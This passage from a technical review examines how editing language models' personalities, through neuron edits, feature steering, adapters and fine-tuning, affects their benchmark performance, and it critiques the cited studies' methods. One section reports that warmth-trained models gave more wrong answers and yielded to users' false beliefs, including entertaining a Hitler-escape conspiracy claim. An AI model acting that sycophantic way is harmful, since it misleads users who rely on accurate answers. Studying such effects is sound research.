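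Zheng and colleagues propose that lowering a trait usually reduces capability more than raising one because lowering it inhibits the model's normal way of expressing itself, while raising it amplifies what is already there. Their own, smaller edit gives a different result.

### Editing fewer neurons

DPN-LE, Zheng and colleagues' alternative, changes about 0.5% of the neurons in each of layers 12 to 31, roughly 1,400 in all. It reduced the average GSM8K loss from 16.0 to 10.3 points when they raised a trait, and from 40.8 to 5.1 points when they lowered one. The last column below repeats the NPTI figures for comparison.

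| Trait | Raised | Lowered | Common | Direction-dependent | Same, under NPTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −15.6 | −5.0 | −10.3 | −5.3 | +24.2 |
| Extraversion | −6.0 | −13.2 | −9.6 | +3.6 | +22.9 |
| Agreeableness | −5.8 | +1.1 | −2.3 | −3.5 | +9.1 |
| Neuroticism | −18.8 | −7.0 | −12.9 | −5.9 | −6.3 |
| Conscientiousness | −5.4 | −1.7 | −3.5 | −1.9 | +12.1 |

Lowering openness, agreeableness or conscientiousness did more harm than raising it under NPTI but less harm under DPN-LE, although the model and the benchmark were the same. This pattern can't be a fixed property of the traits, and it counts against the idea that suppressing a trait is inherently harder for the model. Only for extraversion and neuroticism was the more harmful direction the same under both methods.

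The explanation that Zheng and colleagues give for the smaller losses is that NPTI changes many neurons that serve both personality and general knowledge. They infer this from plots in which activations for high-trait and low-trait prompts form separate clusters. The plots show that the model distinguishes the two ends of a trait, but they don't show which neurons it uses for arithmetic. The comparison between the methods can't settle the question either, because the number of neurons was not the only difference:

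- DPN-LE leaves the first 12 layers alone, while NPTI edits all 32.
- DPN-LE adds a fixed amount after the model has multiplied each neuron by g. Since the next step is linear, this is equivalent to adding one fixed steering vector to the output of each edited layer. NPTI's additions depend on the input.
- The DPN-LE edit changed personality less.

The difference in trait change matters most for judging the capability loss. Zheng and colleagues add up the ratings for the two directions, so the maximum is 10 and an unedited model should score about 6. NPTI scored 9.43. DPN-LE scored 9.11 at the best strength for each trait and direction, but its GSM8K results come from a strength of 0.8, where it scored 8.02. At that strength, it changed traits by about 2.0 points, compared with 3.4 for NPTI.

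If the GSM8K loss grows with the square of the strength, scaling each result to the strength that produced the 9.11 score raises DPN-LE's average loss from 7.7 to about 12 points, compared with 28 for NPTI. With this rough correction, DPN-LE would still have a much smaller loss than NPTI, though the gap is narrower than the original figures suggest.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of neurons changed. They kept the strength at 1 and varied the share of neurons that DPN-LE changed in each layer. Fluency and the trait score are both out of 10.

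| Share of neurons | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 1% | 8.60 | 8.46 |
| 3% | 8.68 | 7.78 |

Beyond 0.5%, editing extra neurons barely strengthened the trait but steadily reduced fluency, which is good evidence that editing less relevant neurons causes avoidable damage. The size and form of each change must also matter, not just the number of neurons. At 3%, DPN-LE changes at most about 8,600 neurons, far fewer than NPTI, yet NPTI's fluency was 9.86.

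Increasing the strength of the edit did more damage. With 0.5% of neurons edited, raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 cut fluency for extraversion from 9.20 to 2.67. The trait score also fell, from 8.39 to 6.20, almost back to the level of an unedited model. This supports Xu and colleagues' prediction that a trait can weaken when steering becomes too strong, although a judge may also have trouble recognising personality in broken text.

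### A conflict over the size of the loss

Deng and colleagues had found much smaller losses in their own GSM8K tests of NPTI than Zheng and colleagues did. The unedited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scored 77.9%, and the worst edit, low openness, lowered the score by 4.1 points. Zheng and colleagues found a 66-point loss for the same trait and direction.

Nevertheless, in both sets of results the common loss is largest for openness, followed by extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness. If the order were random, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 120. The direction-dependent part for each trait also has the same sign in both sets. Both teams therefore probably measured the same kind of damage, but the average common loss was about 15 times as large in the later experiment (28.4 points, compared with 1.8).

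Differences in editing strength may explain part of the gap for openness. Deng and colleagues searched only strengths from 0.4 to 0.9 for that trait, presumably because the text deteriorated sooner, while Zheng and colleagues used 1.4. Strength can't explain the gap for extraversion, for which Deng and colleagues searched from 0.9 to 1.5. Lowering extraversion still reduced scores by 3.4 points in one experiment and 60.3 in the other.

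The test procedure is a more likely cause. Deng and colleagues used the settings in LLaMA's official documentation. Worked examples in a prompt, for instance, can keep an edited model using a step-by-step format it would otherwise stop using, and a strict scoring program can exaggerate the loss. Rerunning both procedures on the same edited model and reading the failed answers would show how much of the 60-point drop came from a loss of reasoning ability. Without that test, the large figures are weak evidence of how well the model can still do mathematics.

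Deng and colleagues also found small losses on other tests. Under IFEval's strict scoring, eight of the ten edits lowered the score from a baseline of 75.8% by at most 5.2 points. The edit for high neuroticism lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by 7.0 points, and the researchers noticed that the model sounded anxious and unsure of its explanations. The edit for high conscientiousness raised the scores on all their tests by 0.3 to 0.6 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

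### When every persona moves the score the same way

Chen and colleagues applied NPTI to a wider range of models in April 2026. They compared four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each model on six benchmarks, first without an edit and then with each of ten personas, one for each end of each Big Five trait. The benchmarks were BBH, GSM8K, IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GPQA (expert-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning over long stories).

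Every persona lowered BBH scores in all four similarly sized models. Low extraversion lowered them most, by an average of 39.5. But every persona raised the average IFEval score, by between 10.9 and 15.1.

These figures appear to be percentage points. Chen and colleagues define the change as one accuracy minus the other and divide by the baseline only when comparing model sizes, although they also call the change a "relative deviation". The LLaMA-3-8B results support this reading, since its IFEval score rose from 39.9% to 62.5% with the best persona, a gain of 22.6 points or 56%. If the averages were relative changes, that 56% would add 14 to the four-model average. The average never exceeds 15.1, so the other three models would have gained almost nothing.

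When opposite traits move a score the same way, the trait can't be the main cause. On IFEval, the change shared by both directions is at least +10.9 points for every trait, while the part that depends on direction is at most 2.1 points. On BBH, the simplest explanation is that NPTI disrupts reasoning whichever trait it targets. But disruption doesn't explain why introverted, careless and anxious versions of a model all get better at following instructions.

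A weak baseline could explain the IFEval gains. Chen and colleagues scored the unedited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct at 39.9%, while Deng and colleagues scored the same model at 75.8%, also with strict scoring. Different rules for combining several instructions in one prompt could account for some of the gap. But even the best persona tested by Chen and colleagues scored 13 points below the unedited model tested by Deng and colleagues, who found that most edits reduced the score. The baselines for Qwen2.5 also look odd. The 14B model scored 41.4% on IFEval and the 7B model scored 44.6%, although the 14B model did better on all the other benchmarks.

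Something in the procedure, perhaps a prompt format that led to unsuitable answers, probably lowered the unedited models' IFEval scores, and almost any edit seems to have partly corrected it. These results therefore don't establish that personas improve instruction following. The BBH result is more credible because the baselines are much higher, from 46% to 71%, and every edit lowered the score.

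Results on the other benchmarks are less consistent. On GPQA and MuSR, about 75% of the individual models moved in the same direction as the four-model average. This is close to what chance would produce, since in four coin tosses, 69% on average match the majority result.

Among the Qwen2.5 models, the effects on BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion parameters and much smaller at 14 billion. Larger models may be more robust, but one model is little evidence for a trend. The smaller effects in the smallest model are less surprising, because it scored only 12% on BBH without an edit and its score had little room to fall.

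Chen and colleagues then tried to use the personas to improve performance. For each new question, they found the most similar earlier question and selected all the personas that had answered it correctly. On LLaMA-3-8B, this appeared to beat the best single persona by 10 points on GPQA and 25 on MuSR. But they counted a question as correct if any selected persona answered it correctly. On a question with four options, at least one of three personas guessing independently would be right 58% of the time. A usable system would have to choose one answer, which the experiment didn't test.

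### The comparison with human personality

Drawing on findings from psychology, Chen and colleagues also predicted that high openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and low neuroticism, would improve performance. The direction of the effects matched these predictions in 14 of 19 comparisons, and they suggest that personality affects ability in similar ways in people and language models.

The paper's total of 14 of 19 is hard to reconstruct. It reports that high openness did better on 7 of 8 benchmarks, but only six were used. It also gives match rates of 87.5% for conscientiousness and 57.1% for neuroticism, which look like 7 of 8 and 4 of 7. Together, these three results make 18 of 23, which exceeds the reported total even before extraversion is added.

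Even taken at face value, the result would be weak evidence. Random guessing would match at least 14 of 19 predictions about 3% of the time, but that figure assumes the comparisons are independent, and they aren't. If the low-openness edit damages a model generally, high openness will win on most benchmarks for that reason alone. The evidence is closer to four or five results, one for each trait, than to 19.

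A simpler explanation than a similarity to human minds is that an edit may do more damage when it takes a model further from its usual behaviour. Chat models are already curious, organised, sociable and calm, and all the predictions favour staying close to that character. Zheng and colleagues' smaller edit also counts against the human comparison, because its effects on GSM8K were the opposite of those predicted for both openness and conscientiousness. And the psychological findings are correlations between people, so they don't show that making one person more open would improve that person's reasoning.

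### Feature steering compared with prompting

Features from a sparse autoencoder are meant to be more specific than single neurons. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects capability, using Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and calculates how much to change each one.

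The experiment, from February 2026, used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Sprejer and colleagues requested 14 behaviours, including being humorous, empathetic, concise and authoritative. They compared Auto Steer with no steering, with putting the request in the prompt, and with using Auto Steer and the prompt together. Each model answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option. GPT-4o-mini rated the behaviour and coherence of the answers from 1 to 5.

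| Model | Measure | No steering | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 70B | MMLU accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B | Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |

Accuracy was 20 points lower with Auto Steer than with prompting in the smaller model and 13.5 points lower in the larger one. Prompting did not measurably reduce accuracy in either. Earlier experiments showed that steering can ruin longer text while leaving MMLU scores largely intact, so requiring these models to write out their reasoning probably contributed to the loss. Sprejer and colleagues also counted responses without the required answer tag as wrong, so part of the loss may reflect formatting.

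The average combines very different results for different behaviours. In the 8B model, steering towards being concise, diplomatic or persuasive left accuracy at about 61%. Steering towards being emotional lowered it to 33%, humorous to 32% and educational to 25%. Academic questions already call for concise and balanced answers, so steering towards those qualities may have required less change.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the steering method caused most of the damage, because prompting for the same behaviours didn't reduce accuracy. The comparison is weaker than it seems, since prompting barely changed the behaviour, and a method with so little effect usually won't reduce accuracy much either. Prompting raised the average score by 0.20 in the 8B model and 0.02 in the 70B model, while Auto Steer raised it by about half a point in both.

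Combining the two methods gives better evidence for their conclusion. In the 8B model, the combination produced the strongest behaviour, yet accuracy was 6.6 points higher than with Auto Steer alone. The loss therefore can't simply result from stronger behaviour.

The experiment used only Auto Steer's default strength. A weaker setting might have kept most of the behaviour with much less capability loss. The default may also have been relatively weaker in the 70B model, which would help explain why that model lost less capability.

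### Choosing features with capability in mind

Courtis and Hu included capability in their search for the best settings. Their June 2026 experiment steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B along the Big Five traits at one layer, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They varied how many features to add, how many to subtract and how strongly, and chose the combination with the highest value of

trait score − 0.5 × relative loss on MMLU

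The trait score was the similarity between the model's text and reference texts that express the trait, measured with a separate embedding model. Under this formula, the search would accept a 10% relative loss on MMLU if the similarity rose by more than 0.05. Courtis and Hu say the weight of 0.5 gives equal importance to personality and performance, but the two terms are in different units, so the balance between them is a choice.

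The number of features needed varied by trait. Extraversion needed 9 features added at a strength of 13 and 4 subtracted at a strength of 5. Openness needed 25 features added at a strength of 20, and the result was still hard to detect. Language model judges reliably identified the steered text in 50% of the openness samples and 94% of the conscientiousness samples, while people did so in 30% and 98%.

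Courtis and Hu write that their method maintains high benchmark performance, but they published the combined objective rather than separate MMLU scores. A high combined score could reflect a small capability loss or a large gain in the trait, so it can't be compared with the losses under Auto Steer.

For every trait, the objective rose with steering strength, peaked at about 15 to 20 and then dropped steeply, usually because the text had become incoherent. In their samples, a model steered towards neuroticism at a strength of 10 wrote plausibly about being stressed over bills. At 20 the text was still readable, but at 30 the model produced disconnected remarks about an assistant's reply. Exceeding the best setting by little more than half was therefore enough to make the text incoherent.

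## What fine-tuning, adapters and targeted weight updates cost

In experiments on trait edits, most adapters left benchmark scores almost unchanged at normal strength, but models trained to be warmer gave more wrong answers in conversation. These results only partly support the view of some researchers that fine-tuning reduces capability. Zhixiang Wang (2025), for example, writes in *The Geometry of Persona* that fine-tuning on example answers often degrades general reasoning.

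### How training on a trait can harm other abilities

Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which makes the example answers more probable. For one weight matrix and one token with input x, a basic training step changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η g xᵀ

where η sets the size of the step and g describes how the error on the example depends on the matrix's output. For a different input a, the output then changes by

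ΔW a = −η g (x · a)

A training step on input x also changes a linear layer's output for another input a, unless a is perpendicular to x. Suppose x comes from a chat about weekend plans, a comes from an algebra problem, and the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.3. The step moves the algebra output 30% as far as the chat output, in a direction computed only from the chat. Many such steps can overwrite weights that the algebra depends on.

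Narrow training data makes capability loss more likely. If the examples included algebra, a step that damaged the model's algebra would raise the training loss, and later steps would repair the damage. Training only on chat provides no such correction. A LoRA adapter limits the rank of the weight change, but the change can still affect weights that other abilities need.

The style of the training answers can also cause capability loss. A model trained on short answers may stop writing out its reasoning, and one trained on reassuring answers may stop correcting people. This could happen even if the training overwrote nothing important.

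### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how a friendlier style affects factual accuracy. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 responses, and had GPT-4o rewrite each response as if from a close and supportive friend, with instructions to keep every fact.

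They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. They trained the first four with rank-8 LoRA adapters and GPT-4o with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which updates all the weights. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes.

The test used 500 questions from each of four sets, except Disinfo, which has only 125. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

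| Test | Questions | Average rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative or friend | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Questions about conspiracy theories and other false claims | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General factual questions | 4.9 |

The unedited models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the test. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, one warm model replied that many believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

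The abstract's larger figure, a rise of 10 to 30 points, describes the worse cases rather than the average. An earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes results for 90 combinations of model and conversational setting, averaged over the four tests. The rise was at least 10 points in about a third of them, nearly all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest rise was 27.5 points.

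### Sadness and false beliefs

The settings varied what the user said along with the question. Some users expressed an emotion, such as sadness or anger. Others expressed closeness to the model, treated it as a superior or a subordinate, or said the answer was important or unimportant. In half the settings, the user also stated a false belief about the answer.

Sadness widened the gap between warm and original models the most, from 7.4 to 11.9 points. When the user looked up to the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. But the preprint's results for individual models show that the effect of sadness was far from uniform:

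| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Sadness and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

Each figure shows how many percentage points higher the warm model's error rate was than the original's. When prompts contained no false belief, user sadness widened this gap in both Llama models and in Qwen, but narrowed it in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Developers therefore can't assume that sad users will get the least accurate answers from every warm model.

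When users stated a false belief, warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' across all settings. Much of this gap existed without the false belief. In the setting with no emotional or social context, stating a false belief lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points in the original models and 6.7 in the warm models. Warmth training therefore made the models only slightly more likely to give in to a false belief in a neutral conversation.

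### Length, refusals and grading

Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers contained more errors. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that every 100 extra characters lowered the error rate by 0.32 points. The difference of 143 characters would explain only about 0.5 of the 7.4 points, which agrees with their estimate of 7.0 points after adjusting for length. However, this adjustment ignores how much of each answer is sympathy, and answers of equal length can contain very different amounts of information.

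Refusals may also skew the comparison, because the researchers left them out of the scores on every test except Disinfo. The original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts, while the warm version refused 50. If the original refused mostly hard questions, the warm model was scored on a harder set. But the 583 additional answers are about 4% of the total, so even if all of them were wrong, they would add only about 4 points to the warm model's MedQA error rate. Refusals also can't explain the large losses in Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, whose warm versions refused slightly more MedQA prompts than the originals.

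Grading error is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. GPT-4o agreed with one human rater on 90% of answers and with another on 86%, so its error rate was larger than the average effect of warmth. Errors spread equally across warm and original answers would make the gap look smaller than it is, but it would look larger if the grader judged hedged, friendly answers more harshly.

The estimates are based on about 440,000 graded answers to only 1,625 different questions, so the consistency of the result is better evidence than the very small reported p-values. Average error rates were higher on all four tests, and four of the five models did clearly worse on plain questions.

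### Why standard benchmarks missed the loss

The warm models performed about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only these two benchmarks would have concluded that warmth training was harmless in the other four models.

MMLU's one-letter answers can't be the whole explanation, because GSM8K required the models to write out their reasoning, and those scores held up too.

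A better explanation is that the benchmarks rarely triggered the style the models had learned. The effect of a weight edit depends on the input, and exam questions look unlike most of the conversations in the training data. They also create no conflict between being pleasant and being right, whereas correcting someone's belief in a conspiracy theory may. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such conflicts are common in the human-written text that models learn from, and that people who rate answers during a model's earlier training may reward warmth over correctness. Fine-tuning for warmth could then strengthen a tendency the model already had.

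TriviaQA fits this explanation less well. Most trivia questions are unlikely to involve anyone's feelings, yet the error rate rose by 4.9 points. The conversational format may be enough to trigger the warm style and the less careful answers that come with it.

The sampling temperature also differed, at 0.8 for the free-text answers and 0.2 for MMLU and GSM8K. As in Izawa and colleagues' experiment, some of the gap could therefore come from the temperature rather than the tests.

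Asking the same questions in both formats would help separate these explanations. Researchers could turn MMLU questions into free-text requests from a user and TriviaQA into a multiple-choice exam, keeping the temperature fixed. Llama-8B's results suggest the answer will be complicated, since it lost 8.6 points on MMLU but almost nothing on the plain conversational questions.

### The cold-trained models

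To check whether the loss came from warmth or from further training of any kind, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained cold versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They used the same conversations but had GPT-4o rewrite the responses to be direct, concise and unemotional. Depending on the model and setting, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Cold models consistently made fewer errors than warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

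This is good evidence that the style of the answers matters, but it doesn't show that the training was harmless. In the preprint, cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions by 7.1 points, so a colder style can apparently improve accuracy, which could hide damage from the training.

In Qwen-32B, for example, warm training lowered accuracy on plain questions by 9.7 points and cold training lowered it by 1.2. If coldness has no effect of its own, fine-tuning itself accounts for 1.2 points of the warm model's loss and warmth for the other 8.5. If coldness helps as much as warmth hurts, fine-tuning accounts for 5.5 points and warmth for only 4.2. Warmth lowers accuracy in both cases, but its estimated effect is twice as large under the first assumption.

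The comparison is also less exact for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version to keep training stable. A neutral adapter like the one described earlier would separate the two effects more clearly.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried putting the instructions for warmth in the prompt, without any training. Accuracy often fell, but less than with training, and not in every case. On plain questions in the preprint, the prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points and raised Llama-70B's by 4.4. Overwritten weights can't explain Qwen's drop, because prompting doesn't change the weights.

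### Scaling a single trait

The warmth experiment tested each edit at one strength. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, varied the strength by rescaling the change in weights. Their dataset, BIG5-CHAT (2024), has 100,000 example dialogues, 10,000 for each end of each Big Five trait. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on each set of 10,000 and took the resulting change in weights, φ, as a personality vector. They then added each of the ten vectors to the original weights at 20 scales (α) from 0.1 to 2.0, making 200 edited versions of each model.

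In Llama, the correlation between the scale and the trait score was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point questionnaire, where the original model scored 4.2. The trait kept strengthening beyond a scale of 1, so developers can adjust it without retraining the model.

Instruction following remained stable across all the scales on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. But AlpacaEval isn't designed to measure mathematics or factual recall, and warm models can sound helpful while giving wrong answers, so a stable score doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy.

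Baines and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, tested knowledge and mathematics as well. They trained ten LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each end of each Big Five trait, in two stages:

1. A second language model, the teacher, wrote a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, following a short description of the trait. Training made the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.
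2. The model then trained on its own reflections about its character and on conversations with itself.

Having the teacher write both the preferred and rejected answers is a sensible precaution, because rejected answers from the model being trained would have differed in general writing style as well as in the trait, and the adapter could have learned both differences. Baines and colleagues found that using the teacher for both gave a cleaner trait change.

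At their normal strength, all ten adapters shifted the intended trait more than any other, with little or no loss on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Multiplying an adapter's weight change by −1 reversed its effect, so the high-neuroticism adapter then affected neuroticism much as the low-neuroticism adapter did. Both the trait change and the benchmark scores held up when the researchers reduced the adapters' rank from 64 to as low as 1. Shifting a personality trait may therefore require only a very simple change to each weight matrix.

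Stronger scales did reduce performance, but the reduction appeared much smaller in larger models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. However, MMLU was the only capability benchmark for models other than Llama, and larger models may keep their MMLU scores while losing accuracy in conversation. In the warmth experiment, Llama-8B was the only warm model to lose accuracy on MMLU, but it lost the least on plain conversational questions, while the much larger Qwen-32B lost 9.7 points.

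### Combining several traits

A developer may want a model that is both more conscientious and less neurotic, for example. The simplest method is to add the weight changes together, each with its own scale. Both teams did this for all five traits at once and found capability losses beyond a similar point.

Sun and colleagues made 32 combinations, one for every choice of high or low on the five traits. Scores on AlpacaEval dropped when the five scales added up to more than 2, so they kept each scale at 0.4 or below. Baines and colleagues combined five adapters at random scales and measured MMLU. They expect little loss when the scales add up to about 2 or less, and a much higher chance of loss above that. The total was only a rough guide, because the loss also depended on which adapters they combined.

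The agreement may be partly a coincidence. A scale of 1 means only the full result of one training run, and the two teams used different training data, training methods and benchmarks.

Still, there is a plausible reason why several weak edits could do as much harm as one strong edit. Suppose each weight change consists of a part c that all the training runs share, such as a chatty style, and a part t that is specific to the trait. Adding five of them at the same scale gives

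α(φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₅) = 5αc + α(t₁ + t₂ + … + t₅)

At α = 0.4, the shared part has a strength of 2, the same as in a single edit at a scale of 2. If the trait parts are equally long and perpendicular to one another, their sum is only 0.4 × √5, or about 0.9, times as long as one of them. The model would receive twice as much of the shared style as from a single edit at a scale of 1, but less than half as much of each trait.

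Baines and colleagues found some evidence of a shared part. They treated each adapter's weight change as one long vector and calculated the ten main directions in which the adapters and the unedited model differed. The direction that accounted for the least variation separated the unedited model from all ten adapters. When they shifted the adapters along it to try to improve them, the adapters lost their effect on the trait. The shared and trait-specific parts may therefore be harder to separate than the formula suggests.

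Conflicts between the trait-specific parts could also cause harm, since one edit may raise a weight that another lowers. Sun and colleagues tried two methods to reduce these conflicts. TIES-Merging discards the smallest changes and keeps only those that agree in sign with the overall direction. DaRE deletes a random share of the changes, here half, and doubles the rest to compensate. When the edits were simply added together, using DaRE raised the average correlation between the chosen scales and the resulting trait scores from 0.58 to 0.65. This improved control of personality doesn't show that the model kept more of its abilities.

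### The neutral adapter

Baines and colleagues also trained an eleventh adapter as a control, using the same procedure but instructing the model in the description not to vary on any of the five traits.

Even so, this adapter changed the model's behaviour. One test measured how often Llama-3.1-8B apologised when the user wrongly objected to a correct answer, and the neutral adapter affected this rate almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness. Someone who compared only the agreeableness adapter with the unedited model would have attributed the whole change to agreeableness, when most of it might have come from the training procedure. The neutral adapter also affected how frustrated Gemma-3-27B sounded when given impossible problems.

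The cause is unclear. An instruction to avoid varying on any trait is still an instruction about character, and it may produce a flat, accommodating style. The teacher's writing or the self-reflection stage could have had the same effect. A second control, trained on ordinary answers with no description of character, would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Editing in a single preference

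Some weight edits have a much smaller target than a trait. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, stored individual user preferences in a model's weights, such as a favourite food or a hobby. They adapted methods designed for changing single facts. Three of these were a LoRA adapter, fine-tuning that counts errors only on the target answer (FT-M), and ROME, which changes one feed-forward matrix by

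ΔW = u kᵀ

This has the same form as the single training step described earlier, but ROME chooses the vectors u and k for one fact. The output for an input x changes by u(k · x), so the edit has a large effect on inputs that resemble k and almost none on inputs nearly perpendicular to it.

Huang and colleagues tested two models before and after editing. The ranges below cover the three methods, each averaged over five edits.

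| Test | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | OLMo-2-7B before | OLMo-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true-or-false questions) | 99.4% | 99.5 to 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.5 to 99.6% |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 84.8% | 84.1 to 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.1 to 83.7% |
| GSM8K | 62.0% | 61.4 to 62.1% | 58.4% | 57.3 to 58.3% |
| NLI (whether one statement follows from another) | 39.6% | 38.4 to 39.7% | 37.3% | 35.9 to 36.6% |

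The largest average loss was 1.3 points, for OLMo on NLI after a ROME edit. Large side effects on these tests are therefore unlikely, but the tests aren't very sensitive. BoolQ was so easy for both models that only serious damage would have lowered their scores. On NLI, where the answer had to be "True" or "False", both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing even before the edit, so the test probably wasn't measuring reasoning properly. The GSM8K prompt allowed only a number as the answer, which would hide damage to written reasoning. NaturalQuestions grading also accepted partial matches.

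Even if the losses are as small as they appear, they are little evidence of how much capability a model would lose from a change to a trait. "My favourite food is ice cream" affects the answers to a few kinds of question, and Huang and colleagues could define success as changing those answers while leaving all others the same. Extraversion has no such boundary, because a more extraverted model should sound different when it explains a recipe, comforts a user or introduces the solution to an equation. No single vector k covers all these inputs and excludes everything else.

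The results also suggest that narrower edits are less useful. ROME was good at producing the preference when asked the original question, but often failed when the question was rephrased or only hinted at the preference. To fix this, Huang and colleagues stored each preference under a cluster of related terms. For a user who likes cycling, they might link "hobby", "pastime" and "leisure activity" to "cycling", "biking" and similar answers. Performance on rephrased and indirect questions improved as the clusters grew, with most of the gain by a size of three. Larger clusters might also increase side effects, since they make the edit apply to more inputs. The researchers compared side effects between editing methods but not between cluster sizes.

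Short-answer tests can also miss side effects of edits this narrow. Pope and colleagues showed this for an edit to ten facts by searching the model's free-text answers. A similar search on a model with one stored preference would show whether it mentions cycling in conversations unrelated to hobbies.

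## Whether weight edits cost less than activation steering

Most adapters left benchmark scores almost unchanged, while many steering vectors and neuron edits lowered them. But the experiments used different models, traits and tests, and some edits changed the trait far more than others, so these results don't show that weight edits reduce capability less. When researchers have compared the methods on the same model, weight edits have usually reduced capability less, though not always.

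### Matching the trait change

A steering strength of 2 doubles the vector added to the activations, while an adapter scale of 2 doubles the change in weights, so the same setting can change a trait by different amounts. A fair comparison requires running each method at several strengths and comparing capability losses where both have changed the trait equally.

The common shortcut of dividing accuracy loss by trait gain can rank the two methods wrongly. Suppose steering raises a trait score by 20 points and lowers accuracy by 2, while an adapter raises the trait score by 40 and lowers accuracy by 6. Steering seems better because it loses 0.10 points of accuracy per point of trait gain, compared with 0.15 for the adapter. But if the trait gain grows in proportion to the strength of the edit and the loss grows with the square of the strength, steering would lose 8 points at a gain of 40, compared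 with the adapter's 6. At a gain of 20, the adapter would lose 1.5 points, compared with 2 for steering. The adapter would therefore lose less accuracy at both levels.

The two methods are easier to compare if one changes the trait more and also loses less capability. Weakening that method until its trait change matches the other's should only widen its advantage in capability, as long as stronger edits do more damage. Another option is to set a limit on capability loss and compare how much each method increases the trait within it, as Raj did for steering alone.

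### When the two kinds of edit are equivalent

Some steering vectors can be turned into weight edits with exactly the same effect. Suppose an experimenter adds αv to the output of a feed-forward network at every token. If m is the list of neuron values and W the matrix that converts them into the network's output, the result is

Wm + αv

A developer could store αv in the model as a constant that the layer always adds. The model would then produce the same text and lose the same abilities as under steering. The cost therefore can't depend on whether the change is in the weights or the activations. It depends on how the change was chosen and how it varies from token to token. (A stored constant isn't equivalent if the experimenter steers only the tokens of the response.)

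More flexible steering rules can also become weight edits. If steering replaces an activation h with Ah + c, the next matrix W receives

W(Ah + c) = (WA)h + Wc

so using WA as the matrix and Wc as a constant has the same effect. *WAQS* (2026) uses this idea for steering that depends on the input. It starts from a classifier whose score is a quadratic function of the activation. The direction that raises such a score fastest is a linear function of the activation plus a constant, so a step in that direction has the form Ah + c.

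Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, studied the reverse problem of reproducing fine-tuning by steering. In principle this is always possible, by adding the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations:

δh = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

But δh is different for every token, so a practical method has to predict it from h with a simple rule.

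For a small weight edit, the output of the feed-forward network changes by approximately

WΔm + ΔWm

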